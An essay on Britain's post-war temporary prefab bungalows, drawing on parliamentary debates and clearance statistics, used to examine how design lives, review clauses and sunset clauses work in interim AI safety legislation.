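# Temporary measures that outlive their design life: Britain's post-war prefabs and expiry dates in interim AI safety rules

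## What a design life is, and what an expiry date does

Between 1945 and 1949 the British government put up 156,623 small factory-made bungalows, known as prefabs, to ease the housing shortage after the Second World War. According to Historic England's *A Brief History of Prefabs*, planners intended them to last no more than a decade, and people still live in some of them today. Lawmakers now face a comparable problem with artificial intelligence. They have to write rules before anyone knows what the rules will need to cover, and some have started adding expiry dates. A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Secretary halt work on an AI model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe, but the order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding of danger. On paper, that limit is much firmer than the prefabs' design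 life, but it is unclear whether such dates hold once people have arranged their work around a temporary measure.

### A ten-year house

In this report, "prefab" means only a temporary bungalow that the government supplied to a local council under the UK's *Housing (Temporary Accommodation) Act 1944*. By Historic England's count, builders also used some form of prefabrication to put up nearly 500,000 permanent homes in the first decade after the war, including the concrete-block Airey house and a timber house from Sweden. The definition excludes these because nobody planned to take them down after ten years, so their survival needs no explanation.

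The ten years were a design life, meaning the period that a thing is built or planned to serve. The European Commission's *Major Concepts of the EN Eurocodes*, a guide to Europe's common standards for structural design, defines a "design working life" as an assumed period of use, with ordinary maintenance but without major repair. Engineers use the figure to choose wind and earthquake loads, allow for fatigue in the materials, and plan upkeep and cost. Designing Buildings' *Design life*, an entry in an online construction reference, lists indicative periods: ten years for a temporary structure, 50 for an ordinary building, and 100 for a bridge. A design life does not oblige anyone to demolish the structure when the period ends. The same entry notes that the law has no agreed definition of the term, so a client who wants the number to bind a builder must define it in the contract.

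A design life of ten years can be read as a maximum or a minimum. In February 1948 Mr Sparks, the MP for Acton, treated it as a maximum when he told the Commons that at the end of ten years the housing scheme's "life is supposed to be extinct". Yet in the same speech, he credited the aluminium bungalows with at least 40 years (*HC Deb 12 February 1948 vol 447 cc691-700*, in Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates). By 1963 another MP was complaining that aluminium bungalows had not lasted as long as expected. The housing minister, Sir Keith Joseph, disagreed. In a written answer (Hansard, *HC Deb 31 January 1963 vol 670 c228W*), he put their promised life at "a minimum" of ten years, and none of them was newer than 1949. The figure once used to say when the houses should go was now used to show that they had lasted as long as promised. Politicians could use it both ways because,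 for most of the houses, the end of the ten years did not by itself require anyone to take them down. It only gave councils a right to ask for their removal, which the minister could refuse if housing conditions required the houses to stay.

### One AI rule, written five ways

A legal rule can have a design life too, if its makers announce that they mean it to be temporary. It can also have an expiry date, when it ends unless someone acts to continue it. The provision that sets this date is called a sunset clause. A House of Commons standing order that dates from 1811 and is still in force requires a bill to state the precise duration of any temporary law in a separate clause or subsection (UK Parliament, 2022).

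A single example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a country wants companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to send their safety test results to a regulator. The duty and its dates are invented. Each version of the duty after the first keeps the opening sentence and adds another.

| Version | Wording | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
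| Open-ended | From 1 January 2028, a developer must report its safety tests to the regulator. | The duty stays in force. |
| Stop-gap | Parliament intends to replace this duty with a full testing law within three years. | The duty stays in force, however late the full law is. |
| Reviewed | The minister must publish a review of this duty by 31 December 2030. | The minister has broken the law, and the duty stays in force. |
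| Sunset | This duty ends at the end of 31 December 2030. | The duty ends. Keeping it takes a new law. |
| Renewable sunset | This duty ends at the end of 31 December 2030, but the minister may, with Parliament's approval, extend it by up to a year at a time. | The duty ends. Keeping it takes only an order. |

All five have a start date, the date from which a rule applies. Under the UK Parliament's *Interpretation Act 1978*, which lays down how to read other Acts, a provision takes effect at the beginning of the day it names, or on the day of royal assent if it names none. If nobody acts before then, the duty begins. Legislators who get nervous in 2027 can postpone the start date to 2029, and newspapers may then report that they have "delayed" or "paused" the rule. A postponed rule has not yet bound anybody, unlike one that expires after being in force.

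A stop-gap rule is an interim rule that legislators adopt to serve until a fuller one replaces it. Interim rules can carry an expiry date, but a stop-gap rule has only a statement of intent, the legal equivalent of a design life. Under Britain's Interpretation Act, an old provision stays in force until its substitute begins. This avoids a gap, but it also means that a stop-gap rule remains in force however late its replacement is.

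A review clause, as in the "reviewed" version, requires someone to re-examine a rule by a set date, but the rule stays in force if nobody does. People often group review clauses with sunset clauses. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* (2018), for example, lists an automatic review as one form a sunset clause can take. British lawmakers have usually kept the two separate. Since 2013 the Interpretation Act has provided, in separate paragraphs, that regulations ministers make under an Act may include a duty to review and may include a date on which the regulations cease to have effect, so a drafter can use either alone. A government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 22nd March 2011* described how the two would combine. Ministers would have to review a regulation within five years to assess whether it had met its aims and whether the country still needed it. If the regulation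 also had a sunset clause, they might have to renew it to keep it in force.

*More Haste, Less Speed* (Kate Ollerenshaw, 2022) traces how a 2015 Act turned the review half of that policy into a legal requirement for regulations that affect business, unless the government explains why a review would be inappropriate. The sunset half, the stronger of the two, survived only as an option.

The last row of the table covers renewal, a decision to continue a measure past its expiry date, whether for another term or for good. It is modelled on a clause in Britain's anti-terrorism Act of 2001, the text of which is given in Better Regulation's *Duration of sections 21 to 23*. Three sections of the Act would expire after 15 months, but the Secretary of State could by order continue them for up to a year, or revive them for up to a year if they had already lapsed. If nobody acts, the rule lapses just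 as it would under a plain sunset clause, but keeping it takes only an order instead of a new Act.

### The default

The right-hand column of the table shows the default, which is whether the measure stays or ends if nobody acts. The rest of the subject depends on this default.

A house stays up by default, without any legal provision. To remove one, somebody has to serve notice, send a crew and rehouse the tenants, while leaving it up for another year takes no decision. A law with a sunset clause lapses unless people who want to keep it find the time, draft the text and win the vote. Those content to see it go need do nothing. Defaults matter most when officials are busy or legislators cannot agree, as happens in most years.

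The 1944 Act has both defaults, in adjacent sections. Section 1 set an expiry date for supply. The government could supply temporary bungalows to councils only until 1 October 1947 unless Parliament decided otherwise, with an exception for houses already in production that the minister had expected to deliver in time. Section 2 covered removal. The minister could remove a bungalow at any time after giving notice. Once ten years had passed from the date of the Act, a council could ask for removal, and the minister had to agree unless housing conditions required the bungalow to stay. If neither the minister nor the council acted when October 1954 arrived, the bungalow lawfully stayed where it was. The drafters plainly knew how to write an expiry date, but they wrote one only for the supply of the bungalows.

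Most prefabs had a design life and a way for somebody to ask for their removal, but no expiry date. (Those in public parks came under a separate and stricter law.) Most prefabs are therefore closer to the stop-gap and reviewed versions of the invented AI duty than to the sunset versions, so a surviving bungalow is not proof that sunset clauses do not work. The bungalows are still relevant to sunset clauses because of what people built around them.

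The default is also separate from the question of whether a measure makes AI safer. Some of the end dates under discussion in the United States apply to preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Hung (2026) quotes the first version of the 2025 budget bill, which would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a later and shorter attempt. If Congress did nothing, the states would regain their powers when such a term ran out, whereas the expiry of the invented reporting duty would remove a safeguard.

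### The rule and what grows around it

A legal rule can outlive its expiry date, and so can the practice that people have built on it. By December 2030, a developer under the invented duty has hired a team of testers and set aside computing time for them. Its contracts with large customers mention the reports, and the regulator employs people who read them. These are examples of embedding, in which people, budgets, contracts and equipment come to depend on a measure, making it harder to end.

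If the duty now lapses, the company does not have to dismiss its testers. It may keep testing because customers ask for it. Or the testing may lead to the rule's renewal, if the testers, the customers and the regulator all lobby for it. Someone who checked only the statute book would conclude that the measure ended in the first case and continued in the second, though the testing might look much the same in both.

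A practice can also fade while its rule is still in force. In a parliamentary committee debate on new penalties for regulators, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 2* (2007), one speaker opposed a sunset clause for this reason. Regulators would have little incentive to take up powers they were going to lose, the speaker argued, and might stop issuing penalties altogether as the date approached. This was a prediction, and the speaker cited no case in the passage. But the argument also applies to AI, where a company that expects a duty to last three years may decide to hire a contractor and wait for it to expire. Sometimes the drafters of a safety rule want it to become routine, and an end date can prevent that.

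A temporary Act can still have legal effects after it expires. The Interpretation Act treats expiry like a repeal, which does not cancel liabilities that people have already incurred or stop proceedings over them, unless the temporary Act provides otherwise. A developer that hid a failed test in November 2030 could still face a penalty in 2031.

The prefabs were becoming embedded before the last ones were built. In the 1948 debate, Sparks pointed out that councils had laid roads and sewers for the bungalows and would have to rehouse the tenants. Both were reasons to keep the houses. But many councils had leased the land for only 10 or 12 years and had promised the owners to clear it, which was a reason to remove them. The junior health minister, John Edwards, replied in the same Hansard report that a council wanting more time could usually negotiate an extension, and could apply to buy the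 land compulsorily if the owner refused.

### Why anyone sets a limit

Legislators put time limits on measures for several reasons. One is uncertainty. Edwards told the Commons in 1948 that it was impossible to predict the position in 1957 or 1958, and a time limit leaves later decisions to people who will know more. Another is emergency. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny* describes how drafters of COVID-19 laws used sunset clauses to keep restrictions from lasting longer than necessary. A limit can also win over reluctant legislators. Jenkinson writes in a user-written glossary entry that sunset clauses typically serve as a concession on controversial proposals. Finally, a limit can force a review. *Sunset clause*, an entry in the UK Parliament's glossary, gives the purpose as letting Parliament decide on the law's merits again.

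Whether renewal counts as success depends on which of these reasons lay behind the expiry date. If legislators renew an emergency power year after year, something has probably gone wrong. If they renew a law after seriously reviewing its merits, the sunset clause has served the purpose given in the glossary. A sponsor who offered the clause only to win votes may have hoped for renewal from the start. Interpreting a count of temporary laws that outlasted their expiry dates therefore requires knowing something about why each law had one.

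### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence is indirect, because nobody can yet observe how a large body of AI safety rules behaves at its expiry dates. Hansard is a good source for what ministers promised about the prefabs, but a much weaker one for what councils then did. Official counts fill some of that gap, though they don't show why councils acted as they did. The closest thing to an experiment is within the housing programme, where prefabs in public parks had a legal deadline and the others had none. However, the two groups also differed in that people want a park back more than they want a building plot back. Theories of why legislatures renew temporary laws help identify the pressures to expect, but not how strong they will be in a given vote. Sunset clauses in other fields provide real outcomes, which deserve more weight than the theories, although writers tend to pick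 the striking cases. AI laws and AI companies' safety policies match the question most closely, but they are also the most recent evidence. Company policies are a weaker guide to how laws will behave, because the company that set the expiry date can usually change it without outside approval.

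## What Parliament promised about removing the prefabs

Ministers promised to remove the prefabs before they introduced a bill to build them. In February 1944 Lord Portal, the Minister of Works, told the House of Lords that none would stand for more than ten years, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Housing in Britain*. The Act that Parliament passed that October contained no such rule. MPs and peers argued about who would take the houses down and what would happen if nobody did, both in the months before the Act passed and again in 1945, when the government wanted to build in public parks.

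### From half a million houses to 156,000

The prefab programme grew out of the Burt Committee, which the wartime coalition set up in September 1942 to look for cheap and efficient ways of building. Bombing had left many people homeless, and the war had interrupted slum clearance. The committee favoured prefabrication, as the Prefab Museum's *Building the post war world* (2016) explains. Churchill made the scheme a public pledge in a radio broadcast on 26 March 1944, *The War and Conditions in England* (Churchill, 1944). He promised half a million factory-made bungalows and called them "far superior to the ordinary cottage", according to The Spectator's *Palaces for the people* (2014).

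The main argument for building houses in factories was a shortage of builders. Henry Willink, the health minister, made it when he introduced the housing bill on 1 August 1944 (Hansard, 1944). The building trades had employed about a million people before the war, and he expected them to have no more than 380,000 when the fighting in Europe ended. That was enough to complete or start 300,000 permanent houses in two years. Building 100,000 ordinary houses in a year usually took about 100,000 building workers, but 100,000 factory-made bungalows would need only 8,000 to 10,000.

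Willink put the cost of a bungalow at about £600, including transport and erection. The government set aside £150 million, enough at that price for 250,000 bungalows, half of what Churchill had promised. Neither the price nor the design lasted. Hansard (1945) records that in February 1945 the government conceded that the steel bungalow it had been exhibiting could not go into large-scale production within a year. It turned to other types, including some from the United States.

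By November 1947 Parliament had already raised the budget to £200 million, and the Minister of Works, Charles Key, was asking for £220 million. His explanation, in Hansard (1947), was that costs had risen by about £40 million in two years. Wages and materials accounted for £11 million of this, transport and storage for £7.5 million, and delays on site for about £8 million. Councils had struggled to prepare sites quickly enough, so the factories' output piled up on disused airfields. The remaining £13.5 million went on the aluminium bungalow, which now cost £1,610. The government had chosen it partly to keep aircraft factories busy. A White Paper that Sparks summarised in the 1948 debate in Hansard put the whole programme at £215.9 million for 156,667 houses, or £1,378 each. (The final count of houses was 44 lower.)

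Shelter Projects' *C.22 UK 1945 Post conflict*, a disaster relief case study, gives a cost of £1,300 to £1,600 for a prefab and £1,000 for a three-bedroom brick house. The prefab figures fit the official accounts, but the brick figure looks low. In November 1945 private builders working under licence could charge up to £1,300 for a permanent house in London and £1,200 elsewhere. Those ceilings included land, roads and sewers, while the prefab estimates, which then averaged £1,165, left them out, as the new health minister, Aneurin Bevan, confirmed in Hansard (1945). A two-bedroom prefab without its site therefore cost nearly as much as the maximum price of a privately built permanent house with one. In return, the government got homes faster and used less building labour.

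The expense also became a reason to keep the houses. Spread over ten years, £1,378 comes to £138 a year before interest and upkeep, and over twenty years, £69. In November 1947 Sparks complained that it was wasteful to spend £220 million on houses that would stand for only ten or twelve years. Less than three months later he asked the government to keep the aluminium ones so that the public would get full value from them.

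### The Act of 1944

Willink's original bill allowed the health minister to remove a bungalow but did not require it. He told the Commons that the financial arrangements assumed an average life of ten years, and that the actual figure would vary with the housing situation in each district. William Gallacher, the Communist MP for West Fife, suggested giving each house a certificate with an expiry date, after which the house would have to close and charging rent for it would be illegal. Willink doubted that certificates were necessary and said that a simple record of when each house went up would be enough.

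In the same debate George Buchanan, the MP for the Gorbals in Glasgow, predicted that the bungalows would stand in Scotland for 20 or 30 years. Willink replied that if after ten years they were still better than anything else available, Buchanan would surely prefer to keep them. The answer was reasonable, but it meant that removing the bungalows after ten years depended on how many other houses the country built.

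When the debate resumed on 26 September, the Scottish Secretary, Tom Johnston, tried to reassure the doubters by denying that the government was offering people "a quasi-permanent house in the guise of a temporary one" (Hansard, 1944). The government aimed to build four million permanent houses within ten to twelve years of normal building restarting, and he hoped this would generally make it possible to take the temporary ones down. Buchanan called it nonsense to talk as though the bungalows were not permanent houses for Scotland. Johnston also announced that the government would amend the bill.

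Willink moved the amendment the next day, adding the council's right to ask for removal after ten years and the exception for housing conditions. According to Hansard (1944), he was responding to a fear that councils "might be saddled with bungalows" for longer than they thought right. He said the government did not intend to keep the houses up for financial reasons once housing conditions allowed their removal. The committee accepted the amendment without further debate.

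The government had a financial reason to delay removing the bungalows. Under section 3 of the Act that Parliament passed on 10 October, councils generally paid the minister for each year that a bungalow stood, except where the land was unusually expensive. Those payments stopped when the house came down. The amendment therefore gave councils some protection against a government that was slow to remove the houses. It did not ensure removal when a council wanted to keep them, whether or not the minister agreed.

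The ten years in section 2 ran from the passing of the Act, so a council could ask for the removal of a bungalow built in 1948 when it was six years old. Until October 1954 only the minister could start a removal, on at least three months' notice. After that a council could ask, but section 2 set no test for whether housing conditions required the house to stay, and no date for the minister to reconsider the decision. It gave no role to tenants, neighbours or the owners of leased land. An owner who wanted a site back had to rely on the lease.

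The Act's only expiry date was 1 October 1947, for the supply of new bungalows. Willink had told the Commons that this date matched the end of a housing subsidy and would give Parliament time to decide what to do next. At the end of October 1947, 24,184 houses, about 15 per cent of the programme, were still unfinished, though the exception for houses already in production allowed some overrun. Key said in November that nobody wanted to extend the programme, and it ended the following year. The expiry date broadly held, but it was easy to keep because stopping supply did not take away any tenant's home and the government did not want to continue.

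Ministers continued to speak as though the houses themselves had a legal time limit. In a committee debate later in November 1947 (Hansard, 1947), Charles Williams, the MP for Torquay, asked whether any rule required the houses to be removed by a definite time. Sparks could cite only another MP's remark and the short leases on some of the sites. Evan Durbin, the junior works minister, said that the programme had a ten-year legal basis and that the government would stand by its guarantee. He added that councils would be responsible for maintaining the houses beyond ten years, even though houses removed on time would not need maintenance after that. In February 1948 John Edwards gave a more accurate account. He said that the houses were temporary, but that people might live in some of them for more than ten years, and that the Act was consistent with this.

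### The argument over parks

In June 1945, shortly before a general election, Willink asked for permission to put bungalows in public parks and other open spaces. Some bombed cities had run out of sites. Manchester, for example, was allocated 3,000 bungalows but had found room for only 1,500. Willink expected 7,000 to 8,000 to go on open spaces across Britain, according to Hansard (1945), and wanted the bill to become law within ten days.

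Because people valued the parks, the government accepted tighter limits on their use. A minister could authorise the use of a park only if the council applied, and only during the two years after the bill became law. In England and Wales, the planning minister also had to certify that it was in the public interest. Each authorisation could last at most ten years, after which the council had to restore the land. Willink told the Commons that other sites might need an extension, but that for open spaces ten years was "final" unless Parliament agreed to more. When Adam McKinlay, a Scottish MP, asked what would stop a minister from issuing another order, Willink answered that no minister could, so extending the expiry date would take a new Act.

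Several members had seen temporary housing outlast its purpose after the First World War. McKinlay remembered clearing some from Glasgow 22 years after it went up. Robin Turton, the MP for Thirsk and Malton, said wooden huts from that war were still standing at Eltham in south-east London. When Turton asked for a power to force unwilling councils to remove the bungalows, David Logan of Liverpool interrupted to ask whether that would apply even if people were living in them. Turton said there was a pledge that the houses were for ten years only. Logan thought they would stay as long as other houses were scarce.

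The next day, in committee, Turton again raised the problem of councils that failed to act. The bill required councils to restore the land but had no provision for one that refused. The chairman had ruled Turton's amendment outside the scope of the bill. Edward Keeling, the MP for Twickenham, wanted the bill to state that the minister "shall" remove the houses, because the 1944 Act used only "may". James Chuter Ede, a Labour MP and former minister, supported them both because he feared that some councils would leave even empty houses to decay in the parks.

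Hamilton Kerr, the junior health minister, gave assurances that any ratepayer could sue a council that kept houses in a park after its authorisation ran out, and that the minister already had the power to remove the houses under the 1944 Act (Hansard, 1945). Ede, who had served on local authorities, replied that councils rarely feared such lawsuits and that it was unfair to expect one ratepayer to fight a council in the High Court. Keeling accepted that the minister had the power but doubted that a minister would use it. His objection was a good one, because a council that wanted to keep its bungalows would not make the request that compelled the minister to act.

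Kerr was also confused about the removal deadline. He first said that the law would end in June 1955 and that the houses would have to be gone by then. When Tom Brown, the MP for Ince, pointed out that builders might not start some of them for another year or two, Kerr said that the limit was ten years from when each house went up.

Other members thought that better drafting could not solve the problem. Sir Robert Tasker said that no minister or Parliament could commit a later one ten years ahead. Sir Geoffrey Mander agreed. If there was still a housing shortage, he said, the government of the day would probably come under pressure to say that things had changed and that the bungalows should stay a little longer. Both still wanted the strongest wording they could get. Sir William Wayland did not want a rigid rule. He thought that some of the structures could last for 50 to 70 years, and that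 it would be wrong to force a council to pull them down while people still needed homes. Another member, Colegate, thought this was why the bill needed strengthening, because the minister had justified building in parks by promising a definite limit and Wayland was already preparing to give it up.

The Commons passed the bill that day without changing it. In the Lords on 11 June, Lord Woolton explained why the government had not added a duty or a new power to deal with defaulting councils (Hansard, 1945). Such a provision would have imposed a cost on the Treasury, which put it outside the scope of the bill, and he thought it unnecessary because any health minister would have strong reasons to restore a park. Viscount Samuel warned that in 1955 there might be a campaign for another Act to extend the ten years, because removing the houses could mean evicting thousands of people with nowhere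 to go. Lord Harmsworth was sure that the houses would still be in the parks after twenty years and would stay much longer.

### Who was right

The critics were worried about two different problems. Turton, Ede and Keeling worried that a council would ignore its duty. The word "shall" would have helped with that, because it would have left the minister no choice. Tasker, Mander and Samuel worried about what a later Parliament might do in a housing shortage. "Shall" was no stronger than "may" against that risk, since a new Act could override either. Samuel wanted the Lords to put on record that they expected the limit to hold, but such a statement could not bind anyone in 1955.

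Parliament later extended the limit for parks, so Tasker, Mander and Samuel were right on that point. Willink was right that a minister could not do it alone, whereas on ordinary sites a minister could refuse a council's request without consulting Parliament. But calling the limit "final", even with the qualification about Parliament, encouraged people to expect more than the bill could deliver. Wayland and Mander both thought that a shortage might make removal difficult. They disagreed about whether keeping the houses would then be a failure or common sense, and the bungalows' survival does not settle that.

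Members predicted almost every outcome, so a correct forecast alone deserves little credit. Lewis Silkin, the MP for Peckham, doubted that many of the bungalows would physically last ten years, while Johnston hoped that four million new houses would make them unnecessary. Buchanan's lower figure of 20 years was close to how long half of the prefabs in England and Wales stood, though he was talking about Scotland. Samuel and Mander deserve more credit because they also explained how the limit would come under pressure.

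The debates are good evidence that Parliament understood the risk before it approved the houses, and that ministers publicly promised to remove them. The debates do not show how many councils asked for removal after October 1954, how often ministers refused, or whether any ratepayer took a council to court over a bungalow in a park.

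## How long the prefabs stood, and why the last ones stayed

In January 1961 the newest prefab in Britain was almost twelve years old. Sir Barnett Janner, an MP who thought the houses had long passed their maximum life, asked the housing minister, Henry Brooke, how many were still occupied. Brooke answered that 109,792 of the 124,455 prefabs in England and Wales, or 88 per cent, were still in use. He said their future was "entirely a matter for the local authority concerned" (Hansard, 1961), and within eight years most of them had gone.

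### Counting the houses

Ministers gave MPs similar counts until the 1970s, and the housing ministry printed others in its quarterly returns. The table combines the 1961 answer with later ones from Hansard (1968, 1972 and 1983). The mid-1964 figures come from Brenda Vale's *Prefabs* (1995), a history of the programme, and the 1966 figures from the Ministry of Housing and Local Government's *Housing Summary* (1966).

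| Date | In use, England and Wales | Share of original number | Of these, bought by councils |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1961 | 109,792 | 88% | no figure |
| Mid-1964 | 88,367 | 71% | 21,014 |
| September 1966 | 70,013 | 56% | 19,211 |
| November 1968 | 49,585 | 40% | nearly 16,000 |
| End of 1971 | about 30,000 | 24% | no figure |
| 1975 | about 15,000 | 12% | no figure |

The original number is 124,455 in the first four rows. The answer for 1971 uses 124,970, which includes 515 bungalows that went to government departments, and the answer for 1975 uses a rounded 125,000.

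At least 92 per cent of the prefabs in England and Wales outlived their planned decade. Brooke had reported 14,663 withdrawn by January 1961. In Hansard (1964), Sir Keith Joseph, a later housing minister, gave the number cleared in each year from 1960 to 1963, which ranged between 5,400 and 6,000 and was 5,443 in 1960. Only about 9,200 had therefore gone by the end of 1959, when every bungalow was more than ten years old.

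Half of the 124,455 bungalows had gone by about the middle of 1967, if the number in use fell steadily. It was 88,367 at the end of June 1964 and fell by 38,782 over the 53 months to late November 1968, or about 732 a month. At that rate, it reached the halfway mark of about 62,228 in June 1967. Starting from the September 1966 count instead gives late July 1967. Builders had finished about 85 per cent of the British programme by October 1947, so a typical bungalow was about 20 years old when half of them had gone.

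Clearance also sped up, from 5 or 6 per cent of the remaining prefabs each year in the early 1960s to about 15 per cent a year from late 1966 until 1975. Most prefabs stood for much longer than planned but did come down, so a bungalow that still has tenants today is not typical of the programme.

Scotland cleared its prefabs faster than England and Wales. Vale counts 14,256 of Scotland's 32,176 prefabs, or 44 per cent, still in use at the end of 1966, when England and Wales had more than half of theirs. By the end of 1971 Scotland had 3,505 left, or 11 per cent. The Scottish Secretary put the 1972 number at about 3,000 (Hansard, 1974), and a later answer gave 1,827 prefabricated houses for 1976 (Hansard, 1980).

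The 1976 figures also vary widely between places. They have no entry for Glasgow but list 354 prefabs in the Highland district of Lochaber. Glendinning's *The Mass Housing Drive* records that East Lothian's county council took 235 prefabs for the area outside its towns. In 1976 the new East Lothian district, which covered a larger area, still had 147.

These counts don't record the houses' ages. When an MP asked for the ages in 1974, the minister said the information was not available (Hansard, 1974), so 20 years is an estimate for a typical house, not a measured average. The counts also track housing rather than buildings, so a bungalow could leave the official count and still be in use. According to the Prefab Museum's *A short history of prefabs*, some people bought dismantled prefabs as holiday homes or farm buildings.

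### Temporary houses under new names

As the number of prefabs fell, officials changed how they described those that remained. The Prefab Museum reports that ten years after the programme ended, the government offered prefabs to councils for £150 each, about a ninth of their average cost. By March 1964, councils in England and Wales owned 21,182 that were still in use, according to the Ministry of Housing and Local Government's *Housing Summary* (1964), which lists them separately from the houses "remaining in use under" the 1944 Act. Councils later converted some of them to permanent use, as a minister confirmed in the 1968 answer.

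Ministers also changed the test for whether a house should go. In Hansard (1956) the Scottish Secretary, James Stuart, still applied the Act's test of housing conditions and would judge each case on its merits. Joseph's description of ten years as a minimum came in 1963. Two years later Robert Mellish, a junior housing minister, said that the better bungalows could generally stay while they provided satisfactory housing, or until the council needed the site for redevelopment. (The answer, in Hansard's *prefabricated bungalows*, made an exception for those on open spaces, which had a legal deadline.)

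In 1944 MPs had argued about what would justify keeping a prefab beyond ten years, but by 1971 ministers were explaining what would justify removing one. The housing minister, Paul Channon, left it to councils to decide whether the houses could still meet a need "satisfactorily and economically". When they no longer could, or when a council wanted the site, the government would consent to their removal, according to Hansard (1971).

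This change needed no vote in Parliament, because for an ordinary prefab the ten years were only a design life. The same could happen to a stop-gap AI rule. A rule with a sunset clause is harder to reinterpret, because it has a fixed end date.

Vale notes that after 1971 officials in Scotland no longer considered the last 3,505 bungalows temporary and counted them as permanent houses in the official statistics. In England and Wales the Housing Finance Act 1972 gave councils sole responsibility for their prefabs, and the government told MPs that November that it no longer kept comprehensive records. In 1974 it could still estimate from councils' demolition returns that about 21,000 prefabs were in use in England alone, but it discontinued the relevant return after 1975. From then on, central government could not readily say how many of its temporary houses were left or investigate why they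 remained.

### What kept them standing

Much of the evidence suggests that the prefabs stayed because other homes were scarce. In 1944 Tom Johnston had hoped that four million new permanent houses would make it possible to remove them. By March 1955 Britain had built just under two million, according to the Ministry of Housing and Local Government's *Housing Return for England and Wales* (1955). Councils also had much worse houses to deal with, so they could reasonably leave the prefabs, which had a bathroom, a fridge and constant hot water, until later. In 1963 councils in England and Wales demolished or closed about 61,000 houses through slum clearance, almost eleven for every prefab removed. At the end of that year they were still housing people temporarily in 35,751 houses they knew to be unfit.

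The timing of the prefab clearances also fits this explanation. Councils in England and Wales completed 97,015 new homes in 1963 and 133,024 in 1965. The number of prefabs removed rose from 5,671 in 1963 to about 7,600 in 1964, according to the Ministry of Housing and Local Government, and by the middle of 1966 the rate was about 10,000 a year. Slum clearance stayed close to 61,000 houses a year throughout, so the faster removal of prefabs did not reduce it. New building may not fully explain the increase, since the legal deadline for prefabs in parks fell at the end of 1965.

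Shortage was only part of the reason the prefabs stayed. Britain passed Johnston's four million in the early 1960s and had built 4.67 million permanent houses by March 1964, when 72 per cent of the prefabs in England and Wales were still in use. The national total is a crude measure, because it does not account for the houses that councils demolished or any growth in the number of households. But local figures point the same way. A minister reported in Hansard (1963) that temporary dwellings made up more than 5 per cent of council housing in 206 of the 1,106 areas that had supplied figures. In the other 900 the share was 5 per cent or less, and many of those councils could probably have replaced their prefabs earlier if they had made it a priority.

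Scotland also fits the shortage explanation poorly. By September 1966 it had completed about 15 new council homes for every prefab it had originally received, compared with 21 in England and Wales, yet it had cleared a larger share of its prefabs. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the ratio doesn't measure how badly people in each country needed those homes.

The law largely let councils decide when to remove the prefabs, and they had little reason to hurry. They gained the right to ask for removal in October 1954, but five years later only about 7 per cent of the prefabs in England and Wales had gone. It is unclear from the counts whether few councils asked or ministers refused. By 1961 refusals were probably rare, since Brooke thought councils should decide and that all 450 councils with prefabs could rehouse the tenants before the houses became unfit. Ministers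 could also have acted without a request, so the government chose to leave the decision to councils.

The government paid councils a subsidy to rehouse the tenants. Hansard records Joseph telling the Commons in 1963 that homes for families from the aluminium bungalows attracted the same subsidy as homes built for slum clearance. This removed one obstacle to clearing the prefabs, but it gave councils no financial reason to empty a sound prefab before a damp terrace. An interim AI rule that ends only at the regulator's request could similarly last because the regulator agrees in principle that it should go but always has something more urgent to do.

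Cheap purchase by councils mattered more for the prefabs that lasted longest than for the rest. Most of the houses that reached fifteen years did so in government ownership, since councils had bought fewer than a quarter of those in use in mid-1964. From then until November 1968, the number that councils owned fell by about a quarter, while the number still under the 1944 Act fell by half.

Council purchases may also explain much of the difference between Scotland and the rest of Britain. Scottish councils had bought only 671 of the prefabs still in use at the end of 1966, about 2 per cent of the original number, compared with 15 per cent in England and Wales. Without the purchased houses, the shares still in use under the 1944 Act were almost identical, at about 42 per cent in Scotland at the end of 1966 and 41 per cent in England and Wales that September. However, councils presumably bought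 the houses they already wanted to keep, in which case the low price would have made that decision easier to carry out but would not have caused it.

The buildings also had to be sound enough to keep, and some of their designers had never expected them to wear out quickly. Vale writes that the group behind the Arcon, a steel-framed bungalow, first thought of it as temporary only in its location, since it could be taken apart and used elsewhere once people had other accommodation. The makers of the timber-framed Uni-Seco wrote that their wartime buildings should last a long time with reasonable maintenance.

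A prefab could stay in use despite being in poor condition, and MPs were already complaining about the aluminium bungalows in 1963. The Independent warned prospective buyers that repairs become uneconomical once the steel frames corrode and the hardboard floors and ceilings rot. Councils could delay that point by spending money on the buildings. According to the Prefab Museum, Ipswich refurbished 127 concrete-clad Tarran bungalows in 2013. Decay therefore helps explain when neglected prefabs had to be removed, but not why one council repaired its bungalows and another let them deteriorate.

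Finally, many residents loved their prefabs. Historic England (2018) describes estates with footpaths and greens where children played outside and most people knew each other. But some of the first occupants harshly criticised the houses, according to Vale's book, and a few readers who commented on Historic England's history remembered cold and damp.

Residents' attachment to their prefabs seldom saved the buildings while tens of thousands were still standing. One former resident told the Prefab Museum of being "heartbroken" when the family had to leave before demolition, and many other tenants must have felt the same way during the 1960s and 1970s, when most of the clearance happened. Residents who wanted to stay had a stronger case once prefabs were rare, because they could then argue that the buildings were part of the country's heritage.

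### Wake Green Road and Excalibur

The Ministry of Works built a row of prefabs on Wake Green Road in Moseley, Birmingham, in 1945, on land and foundations supplied by the city council. They are Phoenix bungalows, with timber frames and asbestos cladding. In 1998 the government gave 16 of them Grade II listing, which means nobody can demolish or substantially alter them without special consent. They were the first prefabs to be listed, according to Historic England.

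Listing protected the buildings, but it did not oblige the council to keep tenants in them. The Prefab Museum's history, which covers events up to 2014, reports that the council was rehousing tenants instead of repairing their homes. The council did not relet the empty ones, and several were falling into disrepair.

Lewisham council in south-east London wanted to replace the Excalibur Estate in Catford, 189 Uni-Seco bungalows built in 1945 and 1946 on land from a public park. The council said it could not afford to bring them up to the national standard for council housing. The Twentieth Century Society, a conservation charity, wanted to protect the whole estate, and English Heritage, the government's adviser on historic buildings, recommended listing 21 buildings.

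In March 2009 the government listed six bungalows. Most of the others had altered windows or doors, which counted against them, so residents who had paid to make their temporary houses more comfortable had unknowingly made them harder to protect. The mayor of Lewisham, Steve Bullock, thought even six was too many. He called the listing "perverse" because the houses were temporary buildings, not "architectural gems".

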